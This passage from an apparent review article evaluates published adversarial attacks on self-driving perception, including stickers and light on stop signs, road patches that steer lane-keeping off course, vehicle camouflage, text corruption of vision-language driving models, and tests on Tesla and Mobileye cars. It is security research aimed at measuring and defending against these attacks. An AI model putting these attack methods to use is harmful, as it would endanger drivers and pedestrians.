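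Neither side tested a car's own sign-recognition system. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023) notes that the early detector experiments used general-purpose models. YOLO had been trained to recognise 80 kinds of object, and the only traffic sign among them was the stop sign. LISA-CNN has just three convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, and one final layer. Researchers were still using it as their only target eight years later, in *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025).

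### Signs and light since 2025

The best recent experiments test at several distances and include a proper control. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) placed a device in front of real signs that emits infrared light, which people cannot see but a camera without an infrared filter records. For each combination of sign, distance and light pattern, they recorded 30 seconds of video and counted the frames that a classifier got wrong. They then switched off the light and left everything else in place. In the main tests, both classifiers read every frame correctly with the light off, so the mounting did not cause the errors.

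With the light on, one classifier misread a stop sign in at least 99.7% of frames at every distance from 5 to 20 m. The classifiers misread a German 30 km/h sign in only 2% to 17% of frames at 5 m, but in 41% to 100% from 10 m outwards. A car approaching that sign might therefore read it correctly only when it is close.

Lighting mattered just as much. One pattern fooled the second classifier in 97% of stop-sign frames at 15 m indoors by day, but in only 0.21% under headlights at night, when the camera could not capture the shape properly. The device does not work in bright daylight either. These limits fit Ji and colleagues' general criticism that light-based attacks need special equipment and the right conditions. Gupta and Passerone's survey lists other attempts using sunlight, headlights, torches and shadows. A shadow would be especially hard for an investigator to recognise as an attack,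 since trees cast shadows on signs every day.

Appearing attacks, which make a detector report a sign that isn't there, seem to be more robust, although the first results were erratic. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues made YOLO v2 detect non-existent stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to produce posters that a detector would mistake for a particular sign. They filmed the posters outdoors from up to 30 m away, at several angles, and measured the light. The detector reported a stop sign in 85.4% of frames in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night. For a 5 km/h speed limit sign, the rate stayed above 96% in all three conditions.

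Appearing attacks, unlike hiding attacks, need to be tested on people, because if people also see a stop sign in the poster, the detector has arguably made no mistake. Ma and colleagues therefore asked 121 people whether images contained a real sign. For the new posters, 21% said yes, compared with 90% for genuine signs. For an earlier method that left the word "STOP" in the image, 68% said yes, so the detector's "errors" on those images are hard to count as errors.

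Other recent results rest on less evidence. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that ordinary classifiers correctly read a speed limit sign altered with a patch in 6 of 16 cases. Those cases come from showing four photographs, taken between 0.76 and 4.58 m from the sign, to each of four models. The results show that the patch works on some models it was not made for, but the sample is too small for a percentage to mean much.

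### Roads, vehicles and pedestrians

Lane keeping needs a different measure of success because a lane-centring system produces a path to steer along, and a small error matters only if it lasts long enough for the car to drift. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) recounts work by Sato and colleagues, in which patches on the road surface caused automated lane centring to leave the lane within a driver's reaction time. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) cautions that only some patches make the network err and go on to cause unsafe driving. That study inserted errors directly into the network's output, using a range taken from earlier work rather than measuring patches itself. This is a reasonable way to study what happens after an error, but it cannot show how often a patch would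 cause one.

The strongest physical test of three-dimensional detection uses a full-size car. Many newer systems combine several camera views into a single overhead map of the surroundings to locate vehicles. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed a camouflage covering in simulation, printed it and applied it to a real Audi. They took 150 samples each with normal paint, an older camouflage and their own, from different distances and directions. They counted only cars that a model had detected in normal paint, to exclude its ordinary misses. With their camouflage, models that the attacker had no access to missed an average of 51.18% of those cars.

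The weakness remains when the target is a solid object seen by several cameras instead of a flat sign. The attack does seem harder, since the attacker has to cover the vehicle. In simulation, a small patch was hardly more effective than normal paint. The simulated detection tests also tested transfer only between fairly similar detectors, because the "unknown" detectors were variants of the same design as the known one.

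In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers filmed from an approaching car while a pedestrian held a sheet of paper. The detector found the person with over 90% confidence when the paper was blank, but missed them when it carried the adversarial patch. Both tests used the same car, camera, person, road and time of day, though the researchers acknowledge that strict control is impossible outdoors.

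The blank sheet matters because any patch covers part of the object. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the same check in digital tests. Three detectors averaged between 50 and 56 on a standard 100-point accuracy score with plain grey, white or random-noise patches, and 28 with the adversarial patch. The paper's physical evidence is much weaker, because it reports "high attack success rates" but supports this with example pictures and no count of failed attempts.

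*Off the Rails* (2026) also shows why controls matter. On one recorded drive, a patch with a random texture had a 100% "success rate" against one driving model, but the model's collision rate did not change. Without this control, a reader might have taken a 100% success rate as evidence of a dangerous attack.

All of these experiments concern road vehicles, and their rates are a poor guide to cameras on aircraft, trains or ships. The same mathematics applies to any image model, so there is no reason to expect these cameras to be immune, but their viewing conditions are very different. Most of the measurements above were taken within 30 m, while a fast train can need more than a kilometre to stop. An aircraft's camera sees a runway from far away and at a shallow angle. A ship usually approaches objects slowly, which gives its camera many more frames to identify them correctly. A credible estimate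 for any of these vehicles would require tests with the cameras, distances and models that apply to it.

### Known models and unknown ones

Comparisons are safest within a single study, where the same researchers test the same object on several models. The table shows how well attacks worked on the model they were made for and on other models.

| Experiment | One trial | Known model | Other models |
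|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, poster hiding a stop sign, indoors | Video frame | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| The same poster, outdoors | Video frame | 72.5% | 40.2% |
| Eykholt and colleagues, stickers, outdoors | Video frame | 63.5% | 18.9% |
| Ji and colleagues, small printed signs, 0.5–1.5 m | Photograph | 78.3% | 43.3–51.7% |
| Ma and colleagues, poster imitating a stop sign, sunny, straight ahead | Video frame | 92% | 64–100% |

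Attacks usually become less effective when transferred to a different model, and the loss is greater in difficult conditions. The 2018 poster worked equally well on both detectors indoors, but outdoors it lost much more of its effect on the detector it was not designed for. A successful indoor test is therefore a poor basis for inferring the risk to a closed commercial system.

Some newer attacks seem to transfer better between models. Ma and colleagues compared theirs with the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) in 1,000 simulated scenes. The older attack succeeded 98.6% of the time on its own model and between 0.5% and 20.4% on seven others. The newer one averaged 82.7% across all eight. A plausible reason is that the older attack adjusts individual pixels to suit one network, while the newer one uses an image generator, which produces larger shapes that many networks have learned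 to associate with a stop sign.

Attacks usually succeed more often in digital tests than in physical ones, as with the milder pattern of Lu and colleagues, but there are exceptions. The newer attack succeeded against one detector, DETR, in 42% of the simulated scenes and 99% of the frames filmed outdoors. The outdoor test was filmed in sunshine and from straight ahead, which may have been easier for the attack than the simulation's random sizes and rotations.

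### Why the rates do not make a league table

The percentages in different rows of the table measure different things, so a 92% attack is not necessarily more dangerous than a 63.5% one.

In a hypothetical video, a car approaches an altered stop sign for 100 frames, and the detector misses the sign in the first 60 and finds it in the last 40. Measured by frame, the attack's success rate is 60%. A system that takes a majority vote over the whole approach would miss the sign, so the rate would be 100%. If the system needs only one detection, the attack fails and the rate is 0%.

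Ma and colleagues argue that their appearing attack, which succeeded in 47.8% of frames at night, could reach a 100% success rate against a commercial system that stores the signs it detects.

The choice of distances can matter even more. A smaller version of the infrared device fooled one of the classifiers in every frame at 10, 15 and 20 m, but in none at 5 m. Its average success rate across the four distances is 75%, but a researcher who left out the 5 m test could report 100% for the same attack.

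The number of frames is also a poor measure of the amount of evidence. Thirty seconds of video from a fixed camera may contain hundreds of nearly identical frames. Eykholt and colleagues took their 15 photographs from 15 different positions, and in that sense the photographs contain more information than a long recording from one position.

Studies also differ in what they count as an error. Some researchers require a particular wrong answer, while others accept any. In the random-crop test on the second classifier, the success rate was 60% by the first standard and 100% by the second. Results for detectors also depend on the confidence threshold above which they report an object. In the 2018 study, the threshold was 80% for Faster R-CNN and 25% or lower for YOLO v2. With the same sign and network, raising the threshold makes a hiding attack look more successful and an appearing attack look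 less so.

Finally, a success rate for attacks on a small classifier given hand-cropped pictures of signs cannot be compared with one for attacks on a detector that has to find the sign in a street. Neither test includes the tracking and planning that follow in a car.

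## Tests of the whole driving system

When a car's detector makes an error, the rest of the driving system may correct it, ignore it or make it worse. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a review of attacks on whole vehicles, found little research on why some attacks that fool a model don't make the vehicle fail.

### How a car absorbs or amplifies an error

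In the settings that Wang and colleagues took from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, the tracker starts following an object after four detections in a row and drops it only after six misses in a row. If a detector misses a share $m$ of frames, and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses every frame in a given run of six is $m^6$, which is about 1.6% when $m$ is 0.5 and 53% when $m$ is 0.9. An attack's effect on tracking is therefore far from proportional to the share of frames in which it succeeds. A longer approach to a sign gives the tracker more chances to lose the sign, but also more chances to find it again.

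Braking sets the deadline. A car travelling at speed $v$ and slowing at a constant rate $a$ needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 35 mph this is about 20 m if the car brakes at 6 m/s², which is hard braking, and 36 m at a gentler 3.4 m/s². The gentler car has to know about the sign when it is nearly twice as far away and looks little more than half as wide.

Delay also reduces a car's safety margin. *SlowPerception* (2024) tested attacks that slow perception down rather than cause errors. Two earlier attacks added about 0.3 seconds, enough time for a car at 30 mph to travel 4 m, and had no effect on a simulated car's driving. A new attack added delays on the order of seconds and caused collisions or stop-sign violations in an average of 97% of cases.

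Planning can also stop an error from spreading. The review *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a published attack that relied on small errors in a parked car's position growing into large errors in its predicted movement. The attack would fail at the first step in Apollo, because the software does not predict the movement of static objects.

Feedback can correct a driving error or compound it. If a car drifts left, a working lane detector locates the lane from the new position, and the controller steers back. But if the detector keeps making the same error, each steering correction takes the car further off course, and the next image comes from a worse position.

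### Missed stop signs that did not matter

In a 2023 study, Wang and colleagues tested three published attacks on stop signs, including the stickers from Eykholt's team, in five pairings with four detectors. None of the original teams could supply their code, so the researchers rebuilt two of the attacks and printed sign images that the third team had shared. Their version of the stickers fooled the detector in 61.0% of frames under the original test conditions, close to the 63.5% in the original paper.

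The team filmed full-size printed signs outdoors on sunny days, at distances from 45 m down to 4 m. Because real signs stand beside the road, they moved the camera along the path a car would take, whereas earlier teams had moved it straight towards the sign. They divided the distance into nine bands and measured how often each detector found the sign in each band, using at least 400 frames per measurement.

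The researchers simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph. The car used a standard tracker, Apollo's lane-following planner, and conventional speed and steering controllers. The researchers took the sign's true position from the simulator and randomly deleted detections at the rates they had measured outdoors. They ran each pairing of attack and detector ten times at each speed, from different starting positions.

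The attacks had made the detectors miss the sign in 5.2% to 71.2% of cases, but the car never crossed the stop line. In every run, it was already tracking the sign by the time it had to brake.

Part of the gap between detector errors and driving errors in this study comes from how it counted detector errors. The figures at both ends of that range are plain averages over the nine distance bands. The 71.2% is for YOLO v2, which could not detect even an untouched sign beyond 20 m, so five of the nine bands counted as almost complete successes for the attack regardless of what was on the sign. By the same average, YOLO v2 missed the untouched sign 66.4% of the time, so the stickers added only about five percentage points. The 5.2% is for Faster R-CNN, which missed the altered sign only in the furthest band, possibly because the researchers used a different trained version from the one the attack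 was made for.

In any one setting, ten runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 28%. Over all 150 attacked runs, the upper limit falls to about 2.5%, but this averages over quite different settings.

The result also depends on hard braking. The braking distances in the main test correspond to a deceleration of about 6 m/s². The researchers later tried one of the original attacks on YOLO v5 at 35 mph with three sets of tracking rules. The attack still caused no violations with hard braking, but with gentler braking it caused violations in 20% of runs under Apollo's rules and 50% under those of Autoware, another open-source system.

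Pedestrians had much less protection. When they wore a printed T-shirt designed to hide them from detectors, an existing attack, collisions occurred in an average of 47% of simulated runs across three detectors and three speeds. The published results don't include a collision rate for ordinary clothes, so the detectors may have missed some of these pedestrians even without the attack.

### Attacks designed for the whole car

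Wang and colleagues then redesigned the stop-sign attacks to account for the whole driving system. The violation rate rose from zero to an average of about 72% across the six settings they reported, ranging from 10% in one setting to 100% in three. (The increase of "around 70%" in their summary is in percentage points.) With the redesigned T-shirt, the average collision rate rose from 47% to 82%.

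The stop-sign results omit three more combinations of attack and speed because the team included only those in which the car always stopped for an untouched sign. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their main results, which show no violations with untouched signs at any speed. The new attacks also assumed white-box access to the detector.

The second result qualifies the first, because the original attacks that failed against a whole driving system had not been designed for one. A tracker and a sensible braking margin made stop-sign attacks considerably harder, but not impossible.

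### Lane keeping

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) targets the automated lane centring in OpenPilot, open-source driver-assistance software that owners can install in many ordinary cars. Because the software limits how fast the steering can turn, a single misleading camera frame moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 mm at 45 mph.

Under constant sideways acceleration, the distance a car drifts grows with the square of the time, so an error that lasts ten times as long moves the car a hundred times as far. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if it moved the car out of its lane within 2.5 seconds, which they took as an average driver's reaction time. This required a drift of 0.735 m on a highway or 0.285 m on a local road.

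The researchers first used 80 scenarios from recorded drives, redrawing the camera images to show the view from where the deviating car would have been. At least 97.5% of the attacks succeeded, in an average of 0.903 seconds or less. In a full driving simulator, they ran the car ten times from each of 18 starting positions on two roads. It hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck every time.

The team tested the effects of printing and lighting separately, using a one-twelfth-scale paper road and OpenPilot's own camera. The printed patch changed the software's steering decision from 0.9° to the right to 24.5° to the left, close to the 23.4° the team had predicted. Because the camera was stationary, the test covered individual steering decisions but not a continuous drive.

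Finally, the researchers drove a Toyota Camry at about 28 mph past cardboard boxes placed just outside its lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten attacked runs and in none of the ten ordinary ones. For the attacked runs, they fed false lane-detection output from their simulation into the software instead of using a real patch, partly to avoid blocking a public road.

The Camry's safety features did not help. The lane departure warning never sounded because it relied on the same lane detection as the steering. The forward collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, too late for a driver to react. Automatic emergency braking never activated. Sato and colleagues suggest that Toyota's system brakes only when a collision is extremely likely. Cardboard boxes may also be a poor test of a system intended mainly for vehicles and people.

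*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* examines these safeguards more closely, using a later version of OpenPilot in a simulator. The researchers added emergency braking, limits on acceleration and a simulated driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds. They tested emergency braking both with the same misled perception and with independent data, and concluded that independent sensors were critical. Steering errors remained hard to counter, although highly alert drivers prevented noticeably more accidents. In these scenarios, basic safeguards and human drivers sometimes did better than a machine-learning defence. OpenPilot also braked dangerously late at times without any attack, so attacks do not cause every collision in such tests.

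### End-to-end planners

*AD²* tested two end-to-end driving agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. Its driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each offence. For example, one collision with another vehicle reduces a perfect score of 100 to 60.

In the worst case, simulated camera blurring cut Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5. Blurring is sensor interference, not an adversarial perturbation. The study's third type of attack is an adversarial perturbation that uses small digital changes to make detectors report objects that are not there. Under this attack, Transfuser scored between 1 and 60, and Interfuser between 35 and 70.

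Interfuser has a separate safety controller, which the researchers credit for its smaller losses. The controller also made it so cautious that it ran out of time on the route even without an attack. In three settings with simulated electromagnetic interference, Interfuser scored 100, well above its score without an attack. The test used a single 1,130 m route, and the researchers did not report how much scores varied between runs. The study is therefore good evidence that severe failures can happen, but not of how often they would.

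*Off the Rails* tested four planners that choose from a fixed set of possible paths. One of them, DiffusionDrive, had a collision rate of about 1% on ordinary images and 2.2% with a patch of random texture. The rate was 13.6% when the attacker used a fixed patch and 38.4% when the attacker could change every image separately. For the other three planners, collision rates were 2.9% to 10.7% with the fixed patch and 25.8% to 50.7% when each image was changed separately. Some of these planners had fairly high rates even without an attack, and the one that reached 10.7% with the patch had 9.3% without it.

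These rates come from NAVSIM, a benchmark its creators describe as "non-reactive", rather than from closed-loop driving. NAVSIM takes the path a planner chooses from recorded images and checks it against recorded traffic. The planner gets no feedback on its choice, so it cannot correct a bad one. The patches were also added digitally to recorded images. A collision in this test means that the planner chose a bad path at one moment, which is more serious than a missed detection but does not show that the car would have crashed.

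### Drivers that use language

Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which can describe a scene and recommend an action in words. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) tested three such models in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* by placing adversarial patches in simulated street scenes. The models gave the attacker's chosen unsafe advice in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without the attack.

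The researchers call these experiments closed-loop, but they scored the advice frame by frame and reported no crashes. The errors lasted 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames on average, and with frames half a second apart, that is at least three seconds of bad advice. That would be long enough to matter if a car followed it, and these failures are probably unlike the isolated misses that a tracker can smooth over.

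In the pedestrian test, the model LeapVAD sometimes gave unsafe advice even when it mentioned the pedestrian. It mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of attacked frames and gave the unsafe advice in 68.4%. These figures add up to 116.6%, so it must have done both in at least 16.6% of attacked frames.

In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) attacked NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, which take camera images and text as input and produce a written explanation and a path. The researchers slightly corrupted the text, as a faulty speech-recognition system might, and left the images unchanged.

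The open-loop test allowed repeated attempts on the same recorded scene and counted a success if any attempt worked. The closed-loop test used 50 simulated drives and applied one random text corruption each time the model ran, without searching for the most harmful one. In up to 72% of these drives, the car strayed substantially further from its reference position than it did with clean text. Most of these deviations may not have been dangerous, but collisions, off-road driving and wrong-lane driving also increased.

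Changes in the model's explanation were only weakly related to changes in its path. The explanation could change without affecting the path, and the path could change while the explanation stayed much the same. A monitor that checked only the explanations would therefore miss some of the dangerous changes.

### Small physical cars

Real vehicles provide a closed loop automatically, and small ones are cheap and safe to crash. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* reports tests on a small robot car driven at 1 to 2 m/s. Each test consisted of five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds of attack, and researchers repeated it ten times. The average steering deviation, in the car's own control units, rose from 0.018 to 0.272 under a one-step perturbation and to 0.419 under a multi-step one.

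Those numbers support only weak conclusions. The researchers inserted the perturbations in software and allowed changes equivalent to about 57 of the 255 brightness steps, compared with the usual limit of 8. Ordinary random noise alone produced a deviation of 0.196. The multi-step attack also ran on the car's processor and cut the frame rate by 68.5%, so slow perception may have caused some of the deviation. The researchers did not measure whether the car left its lane or hit anything.

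*Beyond Crash* evaluates attacks with a more ambitious goal, diverting a vehicle onto a different route, and includes a test on a small Donkey Car. To do this, an attacker has to keep influencing the vehicle through many rounds of perception, planning and control.

The table shows how differently these studies define a failure.

| Test | Closed loop? | What counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, stop signs | Yes, using detection rates measured beforehand | Crossing the stop line |
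| Sato and colleagues, simulator | Yes | Hitting a barrier or truck |
| Sato and colleagues, Camry | Partly, because the team inserted the lane error | Hitting a cardboard box |
| *AD²* | Yes | A lower driving score |
| *Off the Rails* | No | Choosing a path that meets recorded traffic |
| Fernandez and colleagues | Called closed-loop, but scored by frame | Giving unsafe advice |
| Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 72% result | Yes | Straying from the reference position |
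| *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* | Yes | Steering differently (no crash count) |

### Do end-to-end models lose the protection of separate stages?

In the stop-sign study, the car stopped because a tracker had stored the sign and a planner acted on that record. An end-to-end network may lack that safeguard, since it need not represent the sign as an object that can be tracked. The planners in *Off the Rails* chose a path using learned scores, with no separate check for collisions afterwards.

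However, none of these studies ran the same attack on a staged system and an end-to-end one over the same roads. The lane-keeping study also shows that separate stages are not enough to stop an attack. OpenPilot separated lane detection from steering control, but the controller still followed the wrong lane.

Whether a check has its own source of information seems to matter more. The Camry's lane departure warning failed because it used the same lane estimate as the steering. Two of the planners in *Off the Rails* used learned safety scores, including for collision risk, but computed them from the same image features as everything else. When the attacker could change each image, these two still had collision rates of 45.0% and 25.8%. By contrast, emergency braking with independent sensors helped in the OpenPilot simulations.

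An end-to-end system can also have an independent check. Interfuser's safety controller is one example, and Waymo's onboard checking layer may be another, although none of these studies tested it. Without separate stages, a system loses some natural places for a memory or a check, so engineers have to add them deliberately.

### How far the results carry to roads

Simulators can make attacks look either too weak or too strong. The stop-sign study may have made them look too weak, because the researchers deleted detections at random within each distance band. On a real road, misses probably come in runs, which make a tracker drop a sign. The study may also have made attacks look too strong, because the simulated car had no map of stop signs and no second type of sensor, either of which could have helped it.

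Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which results from their simulator agreed well with physical tests of the same set-up. These studies give more reason to trust how the simulated car moves and brakes than to trust its camera images, because the team filmed its signs with a phone, and only in sunshine.

*SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* points out that researchers often connect a detector, a tracker and a predictor and treat the result as a driving system. Full systems such as Apollo and Autoware, however, switch between algorithms depending on the situation, so an attack that works on the simple version may never reach the equivalent part of the full one. Success also depends heavily on the scene, and an attacker would have to create the right traffic situation or wait for it.

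Tests on small robot cars avoid the problem of simulated physics but have other limitations. A robot moving at walking pace has far more time per metre to correct an error than a car at 30 mph, and the one in the 2026 study had a single camera and no second sensor to check it against. The researchers warn that the results may not transfer to larger vehicles.

The most convincing test would have a full-size car with unmodified software drive itself toward a printed patch. Sato and colleagues tested each part of this setup, but never all of them together. They had no access to a private test track, and OpenPilot would not engage on their Camry below 28 mph, which ruled out a slower, safer test.

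## Tests on cars and cameras on sale

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests on Tesla's driver-assistance system by security researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent. They put a few inconspicuous markings on the road surface. Autopilot, which was steering the car, detected the markings as a lane line and followed them into the lane for oncoming traffic. Sato and colleagues later studied a similar attack, but never had a full-size car steer itself toward a real patch.

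Tencent Keen Security Lab also tried to make the car miss a real lane line. The team succeeded only with markings they thought a driver would notice, and concluded that Tesla's lane recognition was robust in this respect. They suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly hidden lines. If so, learning to complete a lane from fragments may also have made the network more likely to detect a false one.

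The third target was the automatic wipers. A neural network controls them by estimating from a camera image how likely the windscreen is to be wet. A barely visible digital change to the image raised the estimate from 0.01 to 0.82 and made the wipers run fast on a dry windscreen. The researchers couldn't reproduce that change physically, but a different image on a television screen had the same effect. They had already broken into the car's computer and could read the network's output, which an ordinary attacker could not do.

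Tesla replied that drivers would never face a television directly in front of the windscreen. It said the lane test was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time. The Register (2019) reported that it was unclear whether Tesla had fully fixed either flaw.

### A speed limit sign and a projected pedestrian

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes the security company's attack on two 2016 Teslas with cameras from Mobileye, a supplier to many car makers. The researchers first designed stickers in a laboratory to fool a classifier connected to a webcam, and the same stickers fooled the cars' cameras almost immediately. They then removed stickers until only one small strip was left, and the camera still read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The cruise control began to accelerate the car, and the driver braked well before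 it reached 85.

The laboratory classifier had worked on signs that were partly covered or had stickers in random positions, so the commercial camera may have been easier to fool. The danger was still limited because, according to McAfee, the car seemed to speed up only with the first version of the cruise-control feature, and only if the driver switched it on in a particular way.

McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about the weakness more than four months before publishing. Neither planned to change existing cars. Mobileye replied publicly that the alteration could also fool a human driver and that the system was there to assist a person (Beene, 2020, *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*). A newer Mobileye camera in a 2020 car read the sign correctly, although McAfee called its testing of that car very limited. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye cameras in 2016, and its newest models at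 the time didn't appear to read signs at all. The weakness therefore became rarer as new cars replaced old ones.

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) used light instead of stickers to fool a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, an add-on device that informs the driver but does not control the car. In night-time tests, the Tesla stopped for a projected image of a pedestrian, according to Cyber@BGU's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*. In a Renault fitted with the Mobileye 630, a projected sign caused the device to notify the driver that the speed limit had risen from 30 to 90 km/h. Nassi and colleagues later hid road signs in digital advertisements. They reported that Tesla's next generation of hardware was also vulnerable.

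Mobileye's executives rejected the finding. They told Ars Technica for *Signs from above* that there was no flaw because the device had detected an image of a street sign and accepted it. They said that in more automated cars, conflicting inputs from sources such as GPS would limit the effect. Tesla declined to comment on a stop-sign result because the researchers had switched on an experimental feature to get it.

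Mobileye's argument has some merit. If a projected sign shows "90", a classifier that reads "90" has read it correctly. The error was that the device did not then check whether the sign was real. The car's response to the projected pedestrian is harder to excuse, because the Model X also had radar and ultrasonic sensors that could have shown that the figure had no depth. Projections are a borderline case of adversarial perturbation, because an attacker can succeed with an ordinary picture and no knowledge of the model.

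### Thirty combinations on four recent cars

These demonstrations proved that particular products could fail, but they gave little idea of how common the weakness was, because each team worked on one or two products until an attack succeeded. Wang and colleagues tried to measure how common it was in commercial cars by choosing the attacks in advance and running every one against every car in their study.

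The researchers borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the US. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limit signs, including one that read both, which gave five functions to test. They picked the three published hiding attacks that had worked on unfamiliar detectors in physical tests: the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, the hiding attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*, and an attack that Jia and colleagues published in 2022. They designed each attack on two public detectors and relied on it transferring to the cars. This gave 30 combinations of function, attack and detector.

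None of the original teams had released their code, so the researchers rebuilt all three attacks. On the original target detectors, one rebuilt attack did slightly worse than its published version (60.5% rebuilt, 63.5% published), one did better (84.5% and 60.5%) and one did about the same (98.7% and 98.8%). Poor copies are therefore unlikely to explain the results that follow.

The researchers drove each car past each altered sign three times, at 5 mph, on the empty roof of a parking structure. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. For a speed limit sign, this is the moment the car passes it, since all three cars wait until then to show a new limit. Every car displayed the unaltered signs correctly in all three runs.

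Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect in any run. The other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, worked in all three runs, for a total of six successes in 90 drives (6.67%). In the original papers, the three attacks had an average success rate of 51.6% against unfamiliar models.

Some of that drop arises because the earlier rates are largely shares of video frames, while the 6.67% is a share of drives. The published rates also did not predict which attacks would work. Jia and colleagues' attack had the highest rate, 89.8%, and had reportedly worked on an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars here. Eykholt and colleagues' stickers had the lowest, 18.9%, and accounted for one of the two successes.

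No attack worked on the vulnerable car's speed limit function, and each successful attack failed on the same car when the researchers designed it using the other public detector. They could only guess why. The manufacturer may have tuned the stop-sign function to avoid false alarms, for example, or the car may use an older model because new designs take years to reach production.

### What the four-car result can support

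Three runs are very few. Three failures out of three are compatible with a true success rate as high as about 56%, and three successes with one as low as about 44%. These ranges can be calculated even when all three results are the same, although Wang and colleagues argue that the lack of variation makes it impossible to calculate statistical significance for a single combination. They also point out that the camera captured the sign many times on each approach, which makes a fluke less likely. More runs would have introduced changes in the light, since 30 for each combination would take at least ten hours.

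The low speed probably made it harder to hide a sign from the cameras, because they had more time to detect it. A car starting 50 m from a sign takes about 22 seconds to reach it at 5 mph, but less than four at 30 mph, a typical speed on many ordinary roads. All the tests took place on sunny afternoons, so they didn't cover rain or headlights. They also measured only what the car displayed, not whether it braked.

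Cars can take speed limits from maps, but map data cannot explain why the attacks failed, because no map would contain a temporary sign on a roof.

The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is too high because it includes all the cars sold by five brands, one of which was not tested, and a brand may use different cameras and software in different models. A safer conclusion is that a published attack designed on a public detector will usually fail to hide a sign from a recent car, but that at least one popular car had a serious weakness.

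### Cars that remember signs

While looking for an explanation, the researchers tested how long the cars stored a sign. They parked each car, showed it a sign for a few seconds at most, hid the sign and waited up to a minute before driving past the spot. Three of the four cars behaved every time as if the sign were still there. They displayed a speed limit when they passed the spot, or kept displaying a stop sign until they had passed it. The fourth car, which reads only stop signs, did not retain the sign in any test.

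This goes well beyond ordinary tracking, which typically keeps an unseen object for no more than about three seconds. It is a sensible design, since a stop sign still applies when a lorry blocks the view. But it changes the odds for an attacker. Suppose a car has $m$ separate chances to detect and store a sign before passing it. Let $h_i$ be the probability that a hiding attack works at chance $i$, and $a_i$ the probability that an appearing attack does. If the chances are independent,

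$$P(\text{sign hidden}) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} h_i, \qquad P(\text{false sign stored}) = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{m}(1-a_i).$$

With ten chances, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each one succeeds overall with probability

$$0.9^{10} \approx 35\%.$$

A false sign that fools the camera only 10% of the time at each chance succeeds with probability

$$1-0.9^{10} \approx 65\%.$$

The much weaker attack wins.

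Independence is as doubtful here as it was for missed frames, because successive views of a sign are similar. If all ten chances succeeded or failed together, the sign would stay hidden 90% of the time and the false sign would appear only 10% of the time, reversing the order found under independence. Real drives probably fall between these extremes, and nobody outside the manufacturers knows where.

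If a hiding attack and an appearing attack have the same success rate at each chance, the appearing attack succeeds overall at least as often, because it has to work only once while the hiding attack has to work every time. With five independent chances and a 50% success rate at each, hiding succeeds 3.1% of the time and appearing 96.9%.

Wang and colleagues applied a version of this calculation to the three hiding attacks. They measured how often printed stop signs fooled detectors at different distances, then averaged over several speeds and a range of times a car might need to store a sign. The "drives" columns below therefore contain calculated results rather than results from road tests.

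| Hiding attack | Frames, known model | Calculated drives, known model | Frames, other models | Calculated drives, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

A hiding attack can fail because it works poorly at a single distance. Against the model it targeted, Jia and colleagues' attack hid the sign in 88.9% of frames in the nearest distance band but in only 3.1% at one of the middle distances, where a car with sign memory would almost certainly have stored the sign.

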